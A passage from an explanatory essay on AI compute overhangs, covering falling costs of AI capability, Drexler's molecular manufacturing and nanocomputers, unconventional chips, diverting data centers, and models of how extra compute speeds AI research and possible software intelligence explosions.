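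Money is less clearly a limit. In June, Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate. But a case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, suggests that financing probably won't be the first constraint on the leading labs.

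### The falling price of a given capability

The price of getting the same work out of an AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of achieving a given test score fell about five- to tenfold a year. It used three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each model, it multiplied the number of tokens used on a test by the lowest market price per token, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

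To find out why, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. They attributed any faster decline among all models to sellers cutting their profit margins. They then divided the open-model figures by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining decline to better methods, including better training data.

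| Yearly fall in the price of a given score | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller profit margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The factor of 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. That 30% comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, which would mean costs fall by only 23%. With that correction, better methods account for a factor of about 3.6, or about 3.1 using Epoch AI's newer estimate that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. Methods matter more than hardware in both cases.

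The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, not just those that set a new record for score or price, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the margin of error included no fall. They suggest that many of these models were built for other goals, such as speed. Prices also fell about 31-fold a year for the highest science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software repair they had just 13 data points, too few to establish that prices had fallen.

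Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The newest models tend to be larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a unit of this work falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much work, reaching that score costs ten times as much as the previous record did. On the science test, higher spending accounted for about half of the measured progress among the best-value models. It mattered much less in mathematics, where a model costing $0.10 to test could match the score of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier.

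For a running overhang, a data center may therefore be able to run fairly few copies when a new level of ability first appears. That number can then grow several-fold within a year on the same chips, as models that need less computing reach that level.

### What an abrupt break would look like

One way to judge a jump is by how many years of ordinary progress it equals, as AI Impacts did for chess programs. If price-performance normally rises by 49% a year, a tenfold improvement in one year would equal nearly six years of progress. No recent year has come close to that; the 91% gain in 2025 equals a little over a year and a half of normal progress, and it came after a period when prices had barely moved. The gain averaged 53% a year from 2023 to 2025.

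Installed compute came closest to a break in trend in 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. That much growth would take almost two years at the current rate, but it came from a surge in spending that started from a much smaller market than today's. Rents have moved more suddenly. A 40% drop in a few weeks would let a customer rent two-thirds more chips for the same money, but it wouldn't add any chips to the world's stock. If the rent had doubled earlier in the year, it would still be 20% above where it started.

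A price war among chip makers could have a larger effect. If Nvidia gave up its entire margin, its prices would fall to about a quarter of today's level, equivalent to three and a half years of normal progress. Such a drop could happen only once, and buyers would still have to find enough memory and electricity. Running ten times as many chips as the world had in January 2026, at the same efficiency, would take more than 100 gigawatts.

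Nordhaus found that progress in computing accelerated sharply around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical calculators. This is the clearest break in the historical record. A comparable break today would probably also require a new kind of machine, or a new way of making machines, such as molecular manufacturing.

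## Whether molecular manufacturing or another source could make computing suddenly abundant

Molecular manufacturing would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. Nobody can do this yet on a useful scale. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the best-known proposal in *Nanosystems* (1992). If his calculations are right, the technology would make possible computers thousands of times more efficient than today's and factories that could copy themselves in hours. Less exotic ways to get a lot of computing quickly include new kinds of chips, factories run by AI and robots, and taking over existing data centers.

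### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. In Drexler's factories, tiny machines would instead press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until a bond formed, which is called "mechanosynthesis". Each machine would do this more than a million times per second. Other machines would join the resulting pieces into blocks, and the blocks into larger ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes Drexler's example of a car. If robots built the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from molecules.

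In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler suggested designed proteins as a starting point for molecular manufacturing and expected great advances in computing. A decade later, in his thesis *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, he developed methods for modelling machines with molecule-sized moving parts. Both works relied on design and calculation, without experiments.

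The computers he analyzed are mechanical. Their gates, the parts that carry out single steps of logic, are made of sliding rods with knobs on them. The position of one rod determines whether another can move, much as a transistor determines whether current can flow. A gate would fit in a cube about two nanometers across and switch in a tenth of a billionth of a second.

*Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a reference book on medical uses of nanotechnology, describes Eric Drexler's benchmark nanocomputer. It has a million gates, fits in a cube about 400 nanometers wide, and executes about a billion instructions per second on 60 billionths of a watt. Matching Hans Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, would take 100,000 of these computers. Together they would use 0.006 watts and fit in a cube about 0.02 millimeters wide, not counting space for cooling and wiring.

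Drexler's overall figure is 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, according to a review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That is about 3,500 times higher than the figure for an H100, which performs about 3 × 10¹² low-precision operations per second per watt. The comparison is rough because an instruction and a low-precision operation aren't the same amount of work.

The hardware might also be very cheap. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests an eventual manufacturing cost of $1 to $1,000 per kilogram, excluding development, distribution and legal requirements. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that making one more product would probably cost about as much as the energy, cooling and raw materials. Electricity would then be the main computing expense. If one instruction did the work of one operation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would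 use about 2,800 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $280 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The heat limit and reversible logic

Erasing a bit, a single 0 or 1, always releases some heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Drexler's gates would release less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switch. This doesn't violate Landauer's limit, the minimum energy released by erasing a bit of information, because the gates mostly avoid erasing information.

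An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs a 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. Once the computer discards the inputs, the information about which they were is lost, and the computer must release heat. A reversible computer keeps its inputs and intermediate results until it has an answer. It then copies the answer and runs the calculation backwards, returning every part to its starting position. In Drexler's design, the rods slide forward one after another and then retract in reverse order, which recovers most of the energy that moved them.

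According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a conventional design erases 0.1 to 1 bit per gate each cycle, while this kind of reversible computer might average less than one ten-thousandth of a bit. That would cut the heat per gate from about 0.7 kT to 0.003 kT (roughly 10⁻²³ joules).

Most of the efficiency improvement in Drexler's design comes from smaller parts that waste less energy, rather than from reversible logic. Suppose that his benchmark computer completes one instruction per cycle and uses all of its million gates each time. If it erased 0.1 to 1 bit per gate, each instruction would release at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. It could then perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ instructions per second per watt, which is 3 to 30 times fewer than Drexler's figure. Even without reversible logic, a computer that reached this heat limit could be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as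 an H100.

A computer that uses reversible logic needs extra gates and memory to hold intermediate results, and extra time to undo its work. Its parts also lose energy to friction-like effects, which shrink only if the parts move more slowly.

Even such efficient gates are difficult to cool when packed so tightly. A solid cubic centimeter of benchmark computers would give off about a million watts. Drexler's proposed cooling system could remove 100,000 watts per cubic centimeter, about as much heat as 140 H100s produce, so the computers could fill only a tenth of the space.

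### Twenty doublings in 56 hours

Drexler calculated that his factories could double the stock of production equipment in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. If a one-kilogram factory and all its copies each made a copy of themselves every 10,000 seconds, after twenty doublings, or about 56 hours, there would be 1,048,576 factories weighing over 1,000 tonnes. The price-performance of chips, growing 49% a year, would take about 35 years to improve by a factor of a million.

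Whether a molecular factory could make every part of another factory, including its pumps, power supply and controls, matters more than the exact doubling time. If people had to supply even one of these parts by ordinary means, growth would slow to the rate at which they could make it. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, predicts that the doubling time would be "mere days or less", but even if it were a week, twenty doublings would take less than five months.

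The calculation also starts with a working factory, so it doesn't include the time to develop one. Engineers would then have to design the products. Drexler's benchmark computer has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, or about 5 billion carbon atoms, so software would have to generate most of the assembly instructions. The first products probably wouldn't work, and finding out why could take months. A flaw in the factory's design would appear in every copy of it.

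Raw materials are cheap, but the factories would need a lot of them at once. The twentieth doubling would require delivering over 500 tonnes of purified feedstock in less than three hours.

Energy is a harder limit. For a proposed assembler, Freitas and Merkle assume that forming each bond wastes as much energy as the bond contains, or about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of solid carbon. The twentieth doubling would therefore require about 3 gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. Ten doublings later, the factories would need about 3,000 gigawatts, close to the world's electricity production. Energy-rich feedstock could supply some of this, but the factories would still have to get rid of the heat.

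Computing alone, however, would not require 1,000 tonnes of factories. The world's AI chips used about 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Only 17 kilograms of Drexler's benchmark computers would use that much power, not counting their memory, wiring and cooling. Once the first factory worked, electricity supply would limit computing much more than processor supply would.

On the same 10 gigawatts, the new computers could do about 3,500 times as much work as the chips they replaced. If installed compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the same increase will take about nine years. Molecular manufacturing could in principle achieve it in weeks, creating a very large running overhang. It would also make some forms of brute-force AI possible. For example, the hypothetical simulation of evolution that needs 3 × 10³³ instructions would take about a year on the new computers at 10 gigawatts.

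### How close anyone is to building it

Open Philanthropy's review, based mainly on conversations with five specialists in the mid-2010s, found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is possible even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of molecular factories, and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

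Some critics may have had Drexler's earlier proposal in mind. His first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), describes tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything, whereas *Nanosystems* describes factories that use a limited range of materials. According to notes from a conversation with Drexler, published by Open Philanthropy (2015), people sometimes mistake criticism of one idea for criticism of the other.

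Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that molecular manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three specialists expected it to take longer. Two of them were physicists who preferred different approaches. Richard Jones favored starting with self-assembling materials such as DNA and proteins, while Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about moving atoms with microscopes.

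The specialists thought someone who followed the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities, unless a large secret project produced it. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. If they are right, computing could grow suddenly, but the long series of inventions leading up to that growth would probably be visible.

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its publications were theoretical. In one set of simulations, a tool that was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, though it always worked in a later, more detailed simulation. Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began trying to do this kind of chemistry on real diamond in 2008, but had only a few blurry images after ten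 months and switched to silicon. Researchers can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into silicon, but diamond is too hard for this.

Progress has been faster recently. A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a small electric current between the two. Researchers often don't know exactly how the atoms at the tip's end are arranged, which makes it hard to control chemical reactions there. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the setup by attaching tall molecules to a surface and moving a flat-ended silicon probe above them. Each molecule acted as a tip that imaged the probe and could then react with a chosen atom on it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed a single hydrogen atom from the probe with no voltage applied.

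The next step was to add atoms, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They removed hydrogen from chosen spots on the silicon, then pressed a molecule against each spot, leaving two carbon atoms behind. They made an X from nine of these pairs, and made a chain of four carbon atoms by adding one pair to another. Building two such chains side by side required four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of completing all four without a mistake was about 70%.

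Small changes to the molecules can make a big difference. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tested the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, where it left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials. They then replaced a germanium atom in its core with carbon and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. The researchers used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape, and in another test they removed a stray atom to correct a mistake.

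All three teams worked at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to sell this technology, and Freitas and Merkle were among the researchers. Their results partly address a criticism from Moriarty, who said in 2023 that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope, though a four-atom chain is a very small step toward one.

AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern in about 25 hours, learning by trial and error which current, voltage and speed to use. A preprint, *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), explains that the software also plans each molecule's path and corrects for drift. The system slides carbon monoxide molecules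 across copper but doesn't bond them into a solid object, and a person still has to repair the tip occasionally.

The table compares the best figures from these experiments with Drexler's proposal.

| | Experiments, 2025–2026 | Drexler's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of one device | About one move per minute | Over a million operations per second |
| Atoms in the product | 18 carbon atoms added | About 5 billion in one benchmark computer |
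| Temperature | −269 °C to −196 °C for mechanosynthesis | Room temperature |

A single device placing one atom per minute would take over 9,000 years to place the 5 billion atoms in one benchmark computer. It would also make far too many mistakes, since a device that succeeds at 97% of steps has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row. Building the computer would require a far lower error rate, or machines that can find and fix their own mistakes.

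Very capable AI might close this gap much faster than people could. It could propose huge numbers of designs and simulate many of them. But accurate simulations of chemistry take a lot of computing, and someone still has to prepare samples, repair instruments and find out why an experiment failed. Automated laboratories would help, but they would also take time to build. Given how far the experiments have to go, nanocomputers seem more likely to follow very capable AI than to precede it. In that case, they would speed up a takeoff that had already begun.

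### Whether molecular manufacturing would be good overall

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to judge molecular manufacturing's overall effect on society by considering its effects on material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, but didn't quantify any of them.

Umbrello and Baum expected the largest benefits of molecular manufacturing to be environmental, since it could make solar panels cheap and help remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could also make precise conventional weapons cheaper, so that countries felt less need for nuclear ones. But it could also let small violent groups build powerful arsenals. They couldn't tell whether better surveillance would do more to prevent attacks or to help oppressive governments.

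Umbrello and Baum thought molecular manufacturing's effect on AI would probably be harmful. Faster computers could shorten the takeoff, leaving people less time to train AI systems to behave well. Better surveillance might help governments find dangerous AI projects, but Umbrello and Baum didn't expect this to outweigh the harm. They quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a very fast takeoff was unlikely but would become more likely as supporting technologies advanced. He therefore wanted developers to build advanced AI as soon as possible relative to nanotechnology, a version of the overhang argument for racing.

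Bostrom also preferred AI to come first, because it could help people manage the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum object that this assumes the technology would otherwise do more harm than good. They tentatively conclude that it would be beneficial overall, though they say nobody can be sure without better estimates.

That conclusion depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much the speed of takeoff matters. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff would add several percentage points to the risk of human extinction could reasonably decide that the added risk outweighs all the benefits. The environmental case for molecular manufacturing has also weakened since 2018, because solar panels have become much cheaper without it.

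### Reversible, optical and other unconventional chips

Engineers can also build reversible circuits from ordinary electronic parts. These circuits recover some of the energy that a normal chip turns into heat, but they have to run slowly to do it. As a rough rule, halving a reversible circuit's speed halves the energy it wastes per operation.

Using slower, reversible chips to save electricity makes little financial sense while chips are expensive. An H100 costs about $26,000 and uses about $600 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, or perhaps $1,200 including cooling and other equipment. If a reversible version cost the same and ran ten times slower, a company would need ten chips to replace one, and would spend an extra $234,000 to save at most $1,200 a year. Reversible chips make more sense if chips become very cheap or electricity becomes very scarce.

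Conventional chips are also far from the heat limit. An H100 uses over 100 million times as much energy per operation as erasing one bit requires. Even if each operation erases 1,000 bits, that leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement. By one estimate, though, ordinary transistors need at least 100 kT to switch, which would reduce the possible improvement to a little under 1,000-fold. Chip designers can therefore make a lot of progress before they need reversible logic.

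Optical chips do some of their arithmetic with beams of light, which can multiply many numbers at once with little heat. But the rest of the computer is electronic, so the chip has to convert numbers into light and back, which takes energy and limits precision. Optical parts also have to be far larger than transistors, because the light they use has a wavelength of roughly a thousandth of a millimeter. If multiplication accounted for 80% of a computer's energy use, and doing it with light took no energy, the computer would still use the other 20%, so its efficiency would improve only fivefold.

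Other designs have similar limits. Chips that calculate inside their memory save the energy of moving data, but they are often less precise. Superconducting chips waste very little energy themselves but need powerful refrigeration. Quantum computers offer large speedups only on certain problems, and it isn't clear that training neural networks is one of them.

A better chip could still cause a jump if existing factories could make it. If installed compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips add 1.5 times the existing stock. If those chips were all ten times as powerful, they would add 15 times the existing stock, and the total would grow 16-fold in a year, equal to about three years of normal growth. But factories couldn't switch that quickly. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a conventional design, needed about a year to take over most of the market. An unconventional chip would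 also need new software and possibly new production equipment.

### Factories run by AI and robots

AI systems could design better chips, run factories around the clock and direct robots that build more factories. If the robots could build more robots, production would grow exponentially, as in Drexler's proposal, but much more slowly, because a new chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and each silicon wafer spends about three months there being made into chips.

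A robot economy would have to grow very fast to expand computing faster than it is expanding now. Installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. If a robot economy doubled its chip factories once a year without improving the chips, compute would grow more slowly than it does now. If it doubled them every three months, compute would grow tenfold in ten months, compared with two and a half years at the current rate.

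The hardest part is probably making the machines that make the chips. ASML's lithography machines contain parts from many specialized suppliers, and robots would have to expand all of those suppliers' factories. The expansion would also require more memory, power plants and raw materials. AI could help sooner by improving chip designs and finding faults on existing production lines. A design that doubled performance could reach customers within months of being ready, but that single doubling would not start explosive growth.

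This route needs no new physics, which makes it more plausible than molecular manufacturing in the near term. But it requires AI and robots that can replace a large part of the industrial workforce, so it couldn't provide the compute for the first such AI. It would mostly determine how much compute became available in the years after that AI was built.

### Diverting existing data centers

The fastest way to get more compute is to take it from other uses. If OpenAI had taken over all of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, it would have had seven to ten times as much as it did. The possible increase for a single training run is larger, because the chips then in operation were equivalent to 120 to 400 times as many H100s as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.5.

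A company could use some of this extra compute to run more copies of a model within days, though chips from a different manufacturer may need new software. Training one huge model would take longer to arrange because the chips are spread over many data centers, and connections between data centers are much slower than those inside them. Engineers can divide training between distant sites, but the chips may then spend more time waiting for data.

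The main obstacles to taking over chips already in use are legal and commercial. A developer could outbid some current users, but other users have contracts, and prices would rise as the developer bought more. In an emergency, a government could do more by ordering data centers to work on a single project. Because most AI compute has gone to the United States, a US government project could in principle control most of the world's supply. But hospitals, banks and other businesses that had come to rely on AI would lose access to it, which would make such an order hard to sustain.

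## How much extra computing speeds up AI research

If an AI lab suddenly had 100 times as much compute, its research would speed up, but probably by much less than 100 times. The size of the speedup affects how dangerous an overhang is, because spare chips are dangerous mainly if developers can quickly use them to build better AI.

### Three uses for extra chips

A lab can use extra compute to train larger models. With the same methods and enough data, a larger training run usually produces a more capable model, which can then help with the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives GPT-3 as an example. It was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

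The lab can also run more experiments. Researchers usually test a new training method on small models before using it on a large one. With more chips, they can test more ideas at once, or test each idea on models closer in size to the one they plan to release.

Finally, the lab can run more AI researchers, because they are software and twice the chips can run about twice as many copies. But the first AIs able to do all of the research may be slow. Eth and Davidson point out that if such an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

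Some steps in AI research have to happen in order. During training, each adjustment of the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips shorten a training run only up to a point. Researchers also often need the result of one experiment to choose the next, and ten one-week experiments run this way take ten weeks, however many chips are idle.

A lab can save some of that time by running possible follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it needs. Suppose each experiment takes a week and has two possible outcomes, each of which calls for a different next experiment. To finish ten steps in one week, the lab could run all the possible experiments at once. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments instead of ten, or about 100 times the compute for ten times the speed. Finishing 20 steps in a week would take over a million experiments, or about 52,000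 times the compute for 20 times the speed. This works only if researchers can design the later experiments without seeing the earlier results.

### The research elasticity

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes the relationship with a simple law:

speed of research = productivity × (research compute)^ε

Productivity depends on how much the lab's current models help with the work. The exponent ε is the research elasticity. If ε is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed of research, and if it is 0, extra compute makes no difference.

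If the elasticity is one half, as Gan assumes, 100 times the research compute makes research 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times the compute makes it 100 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies an elasticity of about 0.7, at which the same increases make research 25 and about 600 times as fast.

The two elasticity values give similar speedups for small increases in compute but very different ones for large increases. If molecular manufacturing multiplied compute by 3,500 on today's electricity supply, research would go about 60 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 300 times as fast with 0.7. No lab's compute has jumped that much, so neither value comes from measuring the effect of such an increase.

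These figures assume constant productivity, so they leave out the benefit of training better models. In Gan's scenario, AI at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as AI at the start would with the same compute. A lab at full speed therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff and three more months to finish it.

A low elasticity also means that giving up compute slows a lab's research relatively little. If Gan's lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to research on more capable models from 50% to 25%, that research slows by only 29% at first. Because the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months, the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. Gan calculates that three labs under a common rule would choose a 69-month takeoff. By the same formula, each would have to cut its research share to about 0.06%.

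### When researchers and chips can't replace each other

An elasticity for compute alone doesn't show what happens if a lab gets more chips but has no one to think of experiments for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both inputs:

speed of research ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here is the work of researchers, whether people or AIs. Research goes about 8 times as fast with 100 times the compute and the same researchers, and about 13 times as fast with 100 times the researchers and the same compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which labor has a larger weight, 0.67. If the weights again add up to 1, 100 times the compute alone would make OpenAI's research only about 4.6 times as fast.

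Once AIs do the research, a lab can use extra chips to run more researchers as well as more experiments. In Greenblatt's model, 100 times the compute and 100 times the researchers would make research 100 times as fast, an elasticity of 1. The real elasticity would be lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, but it should still be higher than in a lab run by people. A value near 0.45 for today's labs and the AI Futures Project's 0.7 for an intelligence explosion could therefore both be right.

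Multiplying the inputs together also assumes that each can replace the other to a moderate extent. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a lab that wants to keep costs down will increase its compute per researcher. In Greenblatt's formula it is always 1. A more general formula lets it vary:

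speed = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C are the factors by which labor and compute have grown, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how much faster research would go for several values, ignoring duplicated work.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the researchers, same compute | 100 times the compute, same researchers | 100 times both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
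| 0 (neither can replace the other) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 13 | 8 | 100 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 35 | 26 | 100 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could make research only 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as fast on the same chips. Unlimited compute with the same researchers would make it at most 1.8 times as fast, so a 100-fold or 600-fold speedup would be impossible unless the number of researchers grew too.

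Whether AI labor can replace compute for experiments matters much more in a hardware freeze than in an overhang. During a freeze, AI labor can grow while compute for experiments can't, so the lack of compute may soon limit research. When an overhang is released, an automated lab can use the new chips to increase both AI labor and compute for experiments.

The weights of 0.55 and 0.67 can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth, because they come from models that assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. Growing labs have also tended to hire people and buy chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell from their records what effect either would have alone.

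### How much compute past inventions needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much compute researchers had used to develop new methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of them concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to calculate the total number of operations in its experiments and the total speed of the hardware.

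Many AI innovations needed very little computing to develop. The experiments that produced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 2.5 million times as many. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat all of the Transformer experiments in about three and a half hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to test. Several do the same arithmetic as before but more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a way to divide the work of training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

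Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about the same share with no more than eight H100s. These counts probably exaggerate the effect of a cap, since researchers could have designed smaller experiments or run their chips for longer. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

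Such caps might matter more in the future. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computing, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and use about 1,000 H100s. Both figures are still 10 to 100 times lower than those for the leading models of 2025. The compute used to train notable models has grown faster, about fourfold a year, so published experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest training runs.

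Barnett's count gives each innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations may not have produced half of the progress. The count also covers only published successes. A lab might try 50 ideas to find one that works, then spend far more checking that it still works in a large model. Labs' budgets suggest that these hidden costs are large. OpenAI spent most of its R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs, which it probably wouldn't have done if a few machines had been enough for that work. Barnett also warns that closed labs, which often work at the largest scales, may have innovations with different requirements.

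Discovering a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. Eight chips were enough to discover the Transformer, but its advantage grows with scale, so a developer limited to eight chips would get much less out of it. A cap on compute could therefore leave most discoveries possible while removing much of their benefit. When the cap ended, the methods developers had accumulated would suddenly become more valuable, adding an algorithmic overhang to the training overhang.

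### Task length if compute grows more slowly

Another way to estimate the value of compute is to ask what would happen if its growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues did this for the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software tasks that agents can complete half of the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

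One study models compute as both improving AI directly and enabling the experiments that lead to better methods. To isolate the direct effect, the study compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used almost the same methods for every size. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models had grown at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in compute had accompanied about a tenfold increase in the length of tasks the models could complete. Dividing 10 by 2.8 leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better methods. In the model, this factor is also due to compute, because better methods are assumed to come only from experiments, which require compute.

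Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth in compute slows around 2028. They forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its old rate. For agents to complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

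The comparison within model families also suggested that each increase in compute might help less than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changed the result much less. Halving compute growth would then slow growth in the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when compute is the only input.

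Both dates for month-long tasks now look too late. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's updated measurements, puts recent growth in task length at about tenfold a year, whereas tenfold growth used to take almost two years. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once labs are spending a sizable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. After that, labs could expand reinforcement learning only as fast as their total compute. If this explanation is right, part of the recent surge came from moving compute to a more productive use, which can't continue indefinitely.

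The four-year delay also assumes that AI researchers can't keep finding better methods without more compute for experiments.

### Whether AI could keep improving on the same chips

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, argue that what they call a "software intelligence explosion" is a realistic possibility. In this scenario, AIs that can do all AI research find better methods, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these find still better methods. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

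Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles in effectiveness when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

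In the table, the first doubling takes one month and the amount of hardware never changes.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in days | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 30, 61, 122, 243 | 8-fold improvement in seven months |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74 | About 30-fold in ten months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 4,000-fold in a year |
| 2 | 30, 22, 15, 11 | No limit after about 104 days, on paper |

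In reality, r would fall as software approached the limit of what the hardware allows. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson think it is probably far beyond the first AIs to automate research, because developers will train those AIs with much more computing than a person's brain uses while they grow up.

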